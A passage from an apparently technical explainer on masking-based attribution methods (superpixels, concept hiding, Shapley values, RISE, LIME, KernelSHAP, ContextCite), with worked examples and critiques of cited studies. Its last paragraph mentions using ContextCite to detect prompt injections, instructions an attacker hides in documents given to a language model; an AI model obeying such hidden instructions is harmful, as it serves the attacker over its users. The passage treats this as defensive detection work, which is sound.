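For photographs, the usual alternative to squares is the *superpixel*, a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A program divides the picture into superpixels before the explanation starts. Superpixels follow edges, so one may contain just the goldfinch's head, and there are far fewer of them than pixels. But the division is final, so if the program joins the beak to the branch behind it, later tests can't separate them.

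Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, show how much the choice of parts can matter. They trained a network to sort scanned documents into types such as invoices, budgets and forms, and explained its predictions with LIME, changing only how the page was divided. They used two standard superpixel programs, Quickshift and SLIC, and text boxes from software that locates printed text.

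| Division of the page | Agreement between runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Grid of 4 by 4 | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |

Agreement is the rank correlation between repeated explanations of the same page. Insertion measures how quickly the score rises as segments are restored, most important first. Deletion measures how quickly the score falls as segments are removed in the same order.

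Text boxes did well on all three measures. The grid's near-perfect agreement is less impressive because it has only 16 cells to rank. The grid also did worse on deletion than either kind of superpixel. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, agreement dropped from 0.843 with a 4-by-4 grid to 0.615 with a 30-by-10 grid.

*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) gives a likely reason. LIME hides about half of the segments at a time. With a few large segments, some of these pictures still show the object and others don't, so the scores vary. With many small segments, nearly every picture is broken up to the same degree, so the scores are all about the same and LIME's linear model has almost no variation to fit. Bansal and colleagues also found that changing the number of superpixels made LIME's average insertion score vary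 130 times as much as changing the random seed did.

Many pages in the document collection carry identification codes that reveal the document type, and the network had learned to use them. Explanations based on text boxes exposed this shortcut, but those based on superpixels often obscured it. An auditor using superpixels to look for a shortcut like the horses' copyright tag could have wrongly concluded that there was none, because the segments had the wrong shape.

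### Words and sentences

Written text is already divided into words and sentences, so the experimenter can skip most of the decisions about how to divide the input. Hiding one word or sentence at a time also takes relatively few runs of the classifier. A film review of 200 words in 12 sentences takes 200 runs by word or 12 by sentence, although testing every pair of words would take 19,900.

Hiding words one at a time causes problems because words change each other's meaning. Suppose a classifier recognises favourable reviews. Hiding "not" in "The acting is not bad" leaves "The acting is bad", which changes the opinion instead of only removing information. The favourable score falls sharply, so "not" receives a large positive attribution that it would lose in "The acting is not good". Hiding "not bad" as one phrase or hiding the whole sentence avoids this, but a long sentence may contain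 both praise and criticism, just as a large patch may contain both a bird and a berry.

Units smaller than a word cause the opposite problem. Language models split many words into fragments, and if the experimenter hides only one fragment, the model can often predict it from the rest, as LaMa did with the rose hips.

### Hiding a named concept

A map of patches or segments still leaves the user to decide what the marked area means. Tokas and colleagues start from the meaning instead. The user supplies a list of concepts in words, and the program looks for places where each one appears. It relies on SigLIP, a vision-language model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called vectors, so that a picture and a fitting phrase point in similar directions. For the concept "smiling" and the class "male", the procedure runs as follows:

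1. SigLIP turns a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling" into a vector. The program subtracts the average vector of many unrelated words and adjusts the concepts' vectors so that they don't overlap.
2. From a collection of faces, the program retrieves the 50 whose vectors are most similar to that of the phrase.
3. It divides each picture into square patches, measures how similar each patch is to the phrase, and hides the patches above *μ* + 1.5*σ*, where *μ* is the average similarity and *σ* the standard deviation. This is about 7% of the patches.
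4. It tries seven fills, including black, white, blur and noise. For each fill it subtracts the vector of the altered picture from that of the original, and it keeps the fill for which the difference points most nearly in the direction of "smiling".
5. It runs the classifier on both pictures and subtracts the probabilities of "male". This is the attribution for one picture.
6. It averages the 50 attributions, leaving out pictures with a poor mask, and divides by their standard deviation.

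The threshold in step 3 hides roughly the same share of the patches for a hat as for an earring, which causes a problem similar to that of patch size. The division in step 6 is meant to penalise concepts that SigLIP locates badly, but it also penalises concepts whose effect really varies. Suppose that hiding a smile lowers the score by 0.12 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and hiding a hat lowers it by 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The smile gets 1.2 and the hat 0.5, although the hat has the larger average effect. Tokas and colleagues advise users to compare the ranking of concepts rather than the values.

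They tested the rankings on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes, and compared them with those from two older methods. TCAV finds a direction inside the network that corresponds to a concept and measures how sensitive the prediction is to it. PCBM trains a simpler model to imitate the network using concepts alone, and takes the attributions from that model's weights. The table gives the rank correlation with reference attributions for three classifiers. For PCBM, it shows the best of three versions in each case.

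| Data and classifier | Hiding the concept | TCAV | Best PCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.208 |
| CelebA, ViT | 0.507 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt | 0.421 | 0.192 | 0.291 |
| COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | 0.315 | 0.030 | 0.168 |
| COCO-Stuff, ViT | 0.342 | 0.085 | 0.211 |
| COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt | 0.257 | 0.117 | 0.214 |

Hiding the concept does best in every row, but the reference attributions also come from hiding. To compute them, the researchers blacked out each concept within a known or computer-generated outline and averaged the change in the classifier's score over 100 pictures. The comparison therefore favours a method that does nearly the same thing and penalises TCAV and PCBM for measuring something else. Correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 on COCO-Stuff are low for such similar methods, and they show that two ways of hiding the same concepts from the same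 classifier often rank them differently.

The result also depends on the vision-language model. With CLIP, a model similar to SigLIP, the correlation for ResNet-18 on CelebA ranged from 0.237 to 0.409, depending on the adjustments in step 1, so some versions scored below TCAV's 0.319. Tokas and colleagues chose SigLIP after comparing these correlations, so the figures in the table are somewhat inflated.

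They acknowledge the objection about the reference values and answer it with an experiment in an appendix. They added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures and trained a separate classifier at each of 11 rates. The more often the block appears, the more a classifier can rely on it and ignore everything else, and the worse it does on pictures without it. The attributions of ordinary concepts should then shrink. Their average size did follow the gap in accuracy between pictures without and with the block, with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV managed 0.27 and −0.42, and no version of PCBM had a positive correlation on both. (The appendix is inconsistent here. Its text describes a correlation with plain accuracy over four rates, while its table gives the accuracy gap over all 11.)

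This is better evidence because the accuracy gap involves no masking, but it supports a weaker claim. The test averages over all concepts, so it shows that the attributions shrink together when they should, but not that the method correctly ranks smiling against lipstick.

### Captions and crop fields

The method needs only a number that changes when something is hidden, so it also works on models that are not classifiers. Tokas and colleagues applied it to ten programs that caption photographs. They added up the probabilities of words such as "he" and "man" in each caption, subtracted those of words such as "she" and "woman", and measured how the difference changed when they hid each of 79 kinds of object. For each program, they listed the 20 objects that pushed it most strongly towards male words and the 20 that pushed it most towards female words. Neckties were on the male list for nine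 programs and toasters for eight, while cakes were on the female list for seven and hair dryers for six.

The result for ties is unlikely to be luck. Each program's list holds 20 of the 79 objects, so an object would appear on two or three lists out of ten by chance. But one or two of the 79 objects would be expected to reach six lists by chance, so the result for hair dryers deserves less confidence.

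The last application is PRUE, a network that finds crop fields from two satellite images of the same place, one from the planting season and one from the harvest. Hiding farmland lowered its probability of "field", and hiding towns or inland water raised it. This held in most of 14 countries. For most kinds of land, hiding the concept in one image was enough to produce the effect. But hiding areas of mixed, complex cultivation in either image alone had almost no effect, while hiding them in both lowered the probability sharply. Tokas and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that such areas look different in the two seasons. A simpler explanation is that either image is enough on its own, as with the two goldfinches, where hiding one bird at a time made both look irrelevant.

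## Necessary parts, sufficient parts and average contributions

The PRUE result for mixed cultivation can be summarized in three ways: neither satellite image is needed, either is enough, or each deserves half the credit. All three summaries fit the same numbers, and they conflict only if a reader takes them as answers to the single question "how much does this image matter?" The third premise of the goldfinch argument usually fails in the same way, because the change in the score depends on a combination of parts, but the map has only one number for each part.

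### Destroying a prediction and preserving it

In deletion, the experimenter looks for a small part whose hiding destroys the prediction. In preservation, the experimenter looks for a small part that keeps the prediction when all else is hidden. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define what each search should find:

- The *smallest destroying region* is the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification.
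- The *smallest sufficient region* is the smallest region that allows a confident classification by itself.

Let *D* be the set of all parts, *S* a subset of *D*, and *u*(*S*) the score when only *S* is visible. The smallest destroying region is the smallest *S* for which *u*(*D* without *S*) is below a chosen low threshold. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest *S* for which *u*(*S*) is above a chosen high threshold.

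The sufficient region and the destroying region can look very different. For a photograph of several seals, Dabkowski and Gal show a sufficient region that contains part of one seal's face, with whiskers. The network classifies this fragment as a seal with over 90% confidence. The destroying region is much larger because hiding it has to remove the evidence for every seal.

The same thing happens in medical scans. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) examines a network that detects bleeding in the brain. In scans with several bleeds, the sufficient regions marked one or two of them but never all, while the necessary regions covered at least part of each. A doctor who assumed the sufficient regions showed every bleed would miss some.

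That work defines both terms with a tolerance *ε*. A set *S* is sufficient if *u*(*S*) is within *ε* of the original score. It is necessary if hiding it brings the score within *ε* of the baseline, which is the average score with everything hidden. On the scans, the baseline was about 0.64, the network's score for an average image. Hiding a "necessary" region therefore only had to bring the score down to about 0.64, which would still count as bleeding with a cut-off of 0.5.

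The replacement value also affects which regions count as necessary. For a network that detects smiles, the sufficient region was the mouth. Hiding the mouth did not destroy the prediction, because the generative model that filled the gap used the rest of the face and still generated smiles. The necessary region also included the dimples and eyes, and when all of these were hidden, half of the generated faces had no smile. Covering the mouth alone with a grey patch might well have been enough to destroy the prediction.

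### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, a part's average effect over all orders of revealing the parts, comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are parts of the input. For part *i* out of *d* parts, the formula is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] · [*u*(*S* with *i*) − *u*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*.

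With two parts there are only two orders, so a part's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the score when shown alone and what the score loses when only that part is hidden. In the photograph of two goldfinches, the left bird raises the score from 0.06 to 0.92 if it appears first and from 0.93 to 0.94 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is 0.435. The right bird's is 0.445. By subtraction, the values were only 0.01 for the left bird and 0.02 for the right.

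### OR, AND and XOR

Three tiny classifiers show what each method can and can't detect. Each classifier's input has two parts, A and B, and a hidden part counts as 0. OR outputs 1 if at least one part is visible, AND outputs 1 if both are, and XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 if exactly one is.

| Visible parts | OR | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
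| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The input to explain has both parts present. The results for A are the same as for B:

| Measure | OR | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output lost by hiding A alone | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Output gained by showing A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smallest sets whose hiding changes the output | A with B | A, or B | A, or B |
| Smallest sets that keep the output, whatever else is visible | A, or B | A with B | A with B |

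Under OR, either part is sufficient, so hiding one at a time changes nothing and misses the evidence. Under AND, the prediction needs both parts and is lost when either is hidden. The Shapley values are 0.5 in both cases, because a part gets full credit when it is added first under OR and when it is added second under AND, and each happens in half of the orderings. Someone who sees only these values can't tell whether the classifier needs both parts or just one.

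With XOR, a part raises the output by 1 if it appears first and lowers it by 1 if it appears second, so its average contribution is 0, even though hiding either part changes the output. The words "whatever else is visible" also matter for XOR, because hiding both parts returns the output to 0, so a plain threshold would count the empty set as sufficient. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* uses a stricter term, *super-sufficient*, for sets that stay sufficient as more parts appear, and for XOR only A and B together qualify.

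These numbers depend on setting hidden parts to 0. If each hidden part is instead set to 0 or 1 at random, each part's Shapley value is 0.125 under OR, 0.375 under AND and −0.25 under XOR. OR and AND now differ only because the average output with everything hidden is 0.75 under OR and 0.25 under AND. Each part still gets half of the total change because the two parts are interchangeable. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) replaces the score with a measure of how strongly the visible parts and the output depend on each other across a whole data set, which gives each XOR part 0.265.

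One remedy is to score pairs of parts as well as single parts. For two parts, the *interaction* is *u*(both) − *u*(A) − *u*(B) + *u*(neither), which is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and −2 for XOR. A negative interaction means that the parts add less together than the sum of what they add alone. The Shapley value gives each part half of the interaction on top of what it adds alone, so part A gets 1 − 0.5 under OR, 0 + 0.5 under AND and 1 − 1 under XOR. This equal split is an instance of a general result that *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) traces to the economist John Harsanyi. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes extended Shapley values that include such interactions for groups up to a chosen size.

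Interaction scores for pairs can also mislead. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) considers classifiers that output 1 when enough parts are visible. Suppose any two of three parts are enough. With the third part hidden, the other two behave like AND, and their interaction is +1. With the third part visible, they behave like OR, and their interaction is −1. The standard Shapley interaction index averages the two values and gives 0 for every pair. The index proposed in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) gives each pair 1/3 instead, which doesn't show that the parts can also replace each other. Reporting every pair also takes many scores, since a 16-by-16 grid of patches has 32,640 pairs.

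### Several smallest sets

OR has two smallest sufficient sets, A and B, and the classifier treats them symmetrically. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a less symmetrical case. Their classifier has four features, each 0 or 1, and assigns class 0 to the input (0, 0, 1, 1). Keeping features 1 and 2 guarantees class 0 for all values of the other two, and so does keeping features 2 and 4. Removing a feature from either set breaks the guarantee. They call feature 2 *necessary* because it belongs to every such set, features 1 and 4 *relevant* because each belongs to at least one, and feature 3 *irrelevant* because it belongs to none.

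They describe a sufficient set of this kind as an answer to "Why?" and a set of features that can change the class as an answer to "Why not another class?" In the example, changing feature 2 is enough to change the class, and so is changing features 1 and 4 together. Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every class-changing set, because otherwise someone could change the class without touching the sufficient set, and it would not be sufficient. A program can therefore work out all the smallest sets of one kind from all the smallest sets of the other.

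There can be many smallest sufficient sets. If any three of a flower's ten petals are enough for a classifier, there are 120 such sets, and if a program returns only one, which one it returns is arbitrary. Covert and colleagues warn that such methods tend to select one member of a group of correlated features, which may mislead the user.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, list all the minimal sufficient sets they find and measure how much of the outcome the list covers. Their two measures are the *probability of sufficiency*, which is the chance of the outcome when a condition holds, and the *probability of necessity*, which is the chance that the condition holds when the outcome occurs. Suppose A and B are each visible half the time, independently, and the condition is "A is visible". A's Shapley value is 0.5 under both OR and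 AND, but these probabilities differ. Under OR, the condition's sufficiency is 1 and its necessity is 2/3, since the output can be 1 without A. Under AND, its sufficiency is 1/2 and its necessity is 1.

### One class rather than another

So far, the question has been why the classifier chose a class at all. A birdwatcher is more likely to ask why the picture shows a goldfinch and not a canary. Here are invented raw scores, from before the network turns them into probabilities:

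| Hidden part | Goldfinch | Canary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Yellow breast | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cap | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The yellow breast is stronger evidence for "goldfinch" than the black cap, since hiding the breast lowers that score by 2 and hiding the cap lowers it by only 1. But the breast is equally good evidence for "canary", so it doesn't help distinguish the two birds. The cap accounts for 2 of the 3 points by which "goldfinch" outscores "canary". Probabilities already partly reflect this comparison, because they add up to 1 across all classes. If these were the only two classes, hiding the breast would leave the probability of "goldfinch" at 0.95.

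*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) draws on social science research which found that people explain events by contrast, in the form "Why P rather than Q?" Shapley values add up to the difference between the score and its average, so they explain why the score is not average. Users rarely choose this contrast, and there may be no real input with the average score. Watson and colleagues describe a loan applicant who wants to know why her credit score is below 700, not why it has its exact value.

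Once the user has chosen a rival class, Shapley values for the contrast are easy to compute. The values for "goldfinch rather than canary" are the values for the goldfinch score minus those for the canary score. Smallest sets can't be subtracted this way, so each new rival requires a new search.

### The case for each question

The main argument for Shapley values is that no other attribution has all four of these properties, known as axioms:

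- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the score with everything visible minus the score with everything hidden.
- *Symmetry*: two parts that make the same difference to every set of other parts get the same value.
- *Dummy*: a part that never changes the score gets 0.
- *Additivity*: the values for the sum of two scores are the sums of the values for each.

One-at-a-time subtraction has the last three properties but not efficiency. Covert and colleagues argue that Shapley values give the most complete explanation, because they divide up the whole score and account for how parts work together. Sarpong and Commey add that axioms hold for every data set, so a dispute over which of two maps is correct becomes a choice about which properties one wants.

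That choice is seldom deliberate. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) points out that the axioms are hard to test and that users rarely check them. Additivity attracts the most criticism. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than symmetry and dummy. The small classifiers above show its drawback. XOR equals OR minus AND in every row of their table, so under additivity the Shapley values of XOR must equal those of OR minus those of AND. Since OR and AND get the same values, XOR gets 0 for both parts.

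In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that any game with three or more players can be changed so that its Shapley values stay the same but the best order for revealing the players changes. The best order is the one with the highest total score over all the steps. They also give two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best order in each game but the worst in their sum. They found these games by random search, so the example doesn't show how often a trained classifier behaves this way. Their alternative drops additivity and efficiency and fits the closest additive approximation to the scores.

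Kumar and colleagues have simpler objections. If a model multiplies independent inputs that average 0, every input gets an equal share of the output, even if one is 10 and another is 0.1. Copying a feature also changes the values of the others. If A and B form the OR example and C is an exact copy of B, A comes first in a third of the orders, so its value falls from 0.5 to 0.33. In the AND example, A's value rises to 0.67. The model's predictions stay the same, but an auditor's result can depend on whether the table contains a duplicate column.

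They also doubt that people want explanations to divide credit. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it has either of two mutations and lives at a certain temperature. People should prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, which is necessary, than by a mutation, which the other could have replaced. If the beetle has only one of the mutations, Shapley values with absent causes set to 0 give the temperature and the mutation 0.5 each. If it has both, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so Shapley values sometimes favor the necessary cause.

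Watson and colleagues consider sufficiency the main interest in most applications. They point out that a Shapley value averages gains in sufficiency over many feature sets, including many of no interest to the user, and they prefer to report only the few sets that matter. A sufficient set can also serve as a rule that the class stays the same as long as these features keep their values. Such a rule is difficult to prove for a large network.

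The strongest criticism of Shapley values comes from researchers who study such rules. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give a model with two features, each 0 or 1. If *x*₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever *x*₂ is. If *x*₁ is 0, the output is 1.5 when *x*₂ is 1 and −0.5 when *x*₂ is 0. For the input (1, 1), *x*₁ alone guarantees the output. When hidden features are averaged over their possible values, the score is 0.75 with neither feature shown, 1 with only *x*₁, 1.25 with only *x*₂ and 1 with both. Revealing *x*₁ therefore raises the score by 0.25 if *x*₂ is hidden and lowers it by 0.25 if *x*₂ is shown, so the Shapley value of *x*₁ is 0, while that of *x*₂ is 0.25.

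Létoffé and colleagues call this misleading. In defense of Shapley values, *x*₂ does shift the expected output while *x*₁ is unknown, and the values measure such shifts. But a reader who sees a 0 beside *x*₁ is unlikely to guess that *x*₁ alone determines the output.

One proposed fix keeps the Shapley formula but changes the score, so that *u*(*S*) is 1 if *S* guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. This gives *x*₁ a value of 1 and *x*₂ a value of 0. It also raises the value of each XOR part from 0 to 0.5. But each part of OR and AND still gets 0.5, so XOR, OR and AND now have identical attributions.

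Changing the question can greatly change which features rank highest. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under the usual score and under theirs, checking sufficiency only on sampled inputs. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking), the average agreement was 0.84 for a small data set of iris flowers, 0.12 for one of chemical compounds and 0.00 for handwritten digits. The digits are a harsh test because neighbouring pixels are nearly interchangeable, so two rankings could pick different pixels from the same stroke.

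## Search by trying many masks

The definitions of Shapley values and smallest sufficient sets use the score for every combination of visible parts. An input with *d* parts has 2^*d* masks, usually far too many to run, so practical programs run a sample and estimate the rest.

RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP are the best-known methods of this kind. They use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on commercial models available only over the internet.

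### RISE: average the scores

The simplest of the three comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it works as follows:

1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones, each with probability 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with smooth transitions, so that the mask has soft edges and values between 0 and 1.
3. Cut a 224-by-224 window out of it at a random position.
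4. Multiply the picture by the mask, which dims the hidden places to black, and record the network's score.
5. Repeat this *N* times and combine the scores.

The attribution of pixel *j* is

*a_j* = [1 / (*N* · *p*)] · Σ *f*(*m·x*) · *m_j*

where the sum runs over the *N* masks and *p* is the average value of a mask, here 0.5. A pixel is visible in about *N* · *p* masks, so this is roughly the average score of the masks that show it. Petsiuk and colleagues use a coarse grid because switching single pixels on and off can change a network's score erratically, and because the number of possible masks would be 2^50,176.

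An invented goldfinch picture with three regions is small enough to run every mask:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Head | 0.60 |
| Wing | 0.40 |
| Branch | 0.05 |
| Head and wing | 0.90 |
| Head and branch | 0.60 |
| Wing and branch | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The four masks that show the head have an average score of 0.75. The average is 0.65 for the wing and about 0.49 for the branch. The branch never changes the score, so its average equals the average of all eight masks. An irrelevant region on a RISE map therefore doesn't get 0, and only the differences between regions are meaningful.

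Suppose the program draws just four masks, which show the head and branch, the wing alone, all three regions, and none. Each region is visible in two of them. The head again gets 0.75 and the wing 0.65, but the branch also gets 0.75, because it happens to be visible in the same two masks as the head. With more masks, the head and branch would not always appear together.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, using the deletion and insertion measures. These are their results for ResNet-50, with the number of runs per image:

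| Method | Runs | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square, 64 pixels wide, stride 8 | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did best on both measures, but it also had eight times as many runs as LIME, so its lead could be due to the extra runs rather than a better method. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge the heavy computation and report that some maps are noisy, especially when the objects in a picture differ in size.

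### LIME: fit a linear model

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is older than RISE. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model that predicts the classifier's score from the mask:

1. Divide the picture into segments, or the text into words.
2. Draw *N* random masks. For a picture, grey out the hidden segments.
3. Run the classifier on each altered input *z* to get its score *f*(*z*).
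4. Give each altered input a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets. Inputs with little hidden count most.
5. Choose at most *K* parts with the lasso, a linear fit that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly 0.
6. Fit the coefficients of the chosen parts by minimising

Σ π(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − *w*₀ − Σ *w_j m_j*]²

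The coefficient *w_j* is the attribution of part *j*. On the three-region goldfinch, with all eight masks weighted equally, the fit gives 0.525 for the head, 0.325 for the wing and 0 for the branch. The irrelevant branch gets 0 because the fit, unlike RISE, compares the masks that show a region with those that hide it.

The choice of width σ can decide the result. In the photograph of two goldfinches, hiding either bird alone barely changes the score, but hiding both cuts it from 0.94 to 0.06. If σ is so small that the picture without birds has almost no weight, the linear model fits the other three scores exactly and gives the birds 0.01 and 0.02, the same values as subtraction. With equal weights, it gives 0.435 and 0.445, which are the Shapley values. Intermediate widths give values between these, so a user can make the birds look irrelevant or decisive by changing only σ.

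Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on product-review classifiers that used at most ten words from any one review, so they knew which words mattered. With 15,000 masks per review, LIME found over 90% of those words on average, for both logistic regression and decision trees. The decision trees are a better test, because logistic regression is already nearly linear. A rival method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often left a tree's prediction unchanged.

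LIME also exposed a bad classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME gave high attributions to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits. Hiding segments can't explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because every segment is sepia. And if the score depends on the parts in a strongly non-linear way, there may be no linear model that fits it, even close to the original input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model predicts the sampled scores and showing the user the result.

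### KernelSHAP: choose the weights that give Shapley values

Equal weights happen to give Shapley values for two parts, but not in general. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, worked out which weights always do. A mask that shows the set *S* out of *d* parts gets the weight

π(*S*) = (*d* − 1) / [*C*(*d*, |*S*|) · |*S*| · (*d* − |*S*|)]

where *C*(*d*, |*S*|) is the number of masks that show |*S*| parts. With ten parts, a mask that shows one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that shows five has about 0.0014. Both extremes count heavily because a nearly empty mask shows what a part adds on its own, and a nearly full one shows what is lost without it. LIME's weights favour only the nearly full masks.

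For the empty and the full mask, the formula divides by zero. The program treats these infinite weights as conditions that the fit must meet exactly:

1. Run the model with everything hidden and with everything visible, which gives *u*(none) and *u*(all).
2. Draw other masks, usually with probabilities proportional to their weights, and record the scores. Hidden features get values from other examples, the marginal draws described earlier.
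3. Find the attributions φ that minimise Σ π(*S*) · [*u*(*S*) − *u*(none) − Σ φ_*j*]², where the inner sum covers the parts in *S*. If step 2 already drew masks in proportion to their weights, they count equally here.
4. While fitting, require all the attributions to add up to *u*(all) − *u*(none).

For the two goldfinches, the left bird alone raises the score by 0.86 and the right bird alone by 0.87, but the attributions must add up to 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88. The separate gains add up to 1.73, which is 0.85 too much. The two masks have equal weights, so the best fit subtracts half of the excess from each gain, leaving 0.435 for the left bird and 0.445 for the right.

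The result is exact if the program uses every mask. It can be exact with far fewer masks if the parts contribute independently. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that the fit then needs only enough different masks to determine all the coefficients.

### Noise that more runs remove, and error that they don't

Attributions vary slightly from one set of random masks to the next. Suppose 2,000 masks leave a region visible and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of those scores then has a standard error of 0.3/√2,000, or about 0.007. Halving that error takes four times as many masks.

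For LIME, the variation can change which features appear in the explanation. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on the same prediction from a random forest of 500 decision trees trained on breast cancer data. LIME selected only three features consistently, and the others varied considerably. The lasso adds to this variation because a small change in the sample can make it select or drop a feature. Running fewer masks saves time, but *BayLIME* (2020) points out that it makes the explanations less consistent.

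The time per run depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 masks to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, but needed around 10 minutes for a picture classified by Inception, a large image network.

Agreement between repeated estimates doesn't guarantee the right answer. Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP, LIME and an older method that samples random orders of revealing the features. They used two decision trees, one with 10 relevant features and one with 3 out of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. KernelSHAP reached accurate Shapley values with fewer runs of the model than the older method, particularly with a lasso penalty. LIME's values could differ significantly from the Shapley values. More runs reduce the noise in LIME's values, but don't remove a difference caused by its weights.

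Newer methods replace the linear model with a more flexible one. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) tests estimators with 10 to 640 runs per feature. With enough runs, an estimator based on decision trees could have an error several orders of magnitude lower than that of Leverage SHAP, a refined version of KernelSHAP, but its performance depended on how well the trees fitted the scores. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) warns that Shapley values read directly off a fitted model may stay wrong even with unlimited runs if the model can't represent the real scores. KernelSHAP avoids this problem because its weights make the linear coefficients converge to the Shapley values even when the scores are not linear.

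Other work tries to use fewer masks. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes never drawing the same mask twice, so the variance falls to zero once the program has used every possible mask. This helps most when there are few features. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses Bayesian experimental design to select the masks expected to give the most information.

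The settings matter as much as the number of runs. Fill colours and segment sizes change LIME's rankings, as described earlier, and the user must also choose σ, *K* and the lasso penalty. Different methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Which sentence produced the answer?

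The same search works on language models. An assistant often answers a question from documents in its prompt, and a user may want to know which sentences led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, treat each sentence in the documents as a part:

1. The model answers the question with all the documents in the prompt. This answer stays fixed.
2. The program deletes a random selection of sentences, each with probability 0.5, and computes the probability *p* that the model would give the same answer. This takes one run and generates no new text.
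3. It converts *p* to log odds, *y* = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], because a linear model can predict any number while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.
4. After *n* such runs, it fits a lasso by minimising Σ (*y* − *b* − Σ *w_j m_j*)² + λ Σ |*w_j*|. The coefficient *w_j* is the attribution of sentence *j*, *b* is a constant and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

One example used 32 masks for a 98-sentence text about Antarctica. An ordinary linear fit can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, because infinitely many solutions fit equally well. The lasso can succeed if only a few sentences matter. Here, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and deleting both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

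Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summarisation. They deleted the one, three or five highest-ranked sentences and measured how far the log probability of the answer fell. They also checked how well the attributions predicted the effect of new random deletions. With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat rankings based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. The second test, unlike the first, somewhat favours ContextCite, because the method learns from random deletions of the same kind.

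This kind of attribution identifies the text that led to the answer, whether or not that text supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and gives a false answer, that sentence should still rank high. This is useful for finding *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in a document. ContextCite ranked the injected text first in more than 95% of the cases tested. Successful attacks are fairly easy to find, however, because one passage then controls the whole answer.

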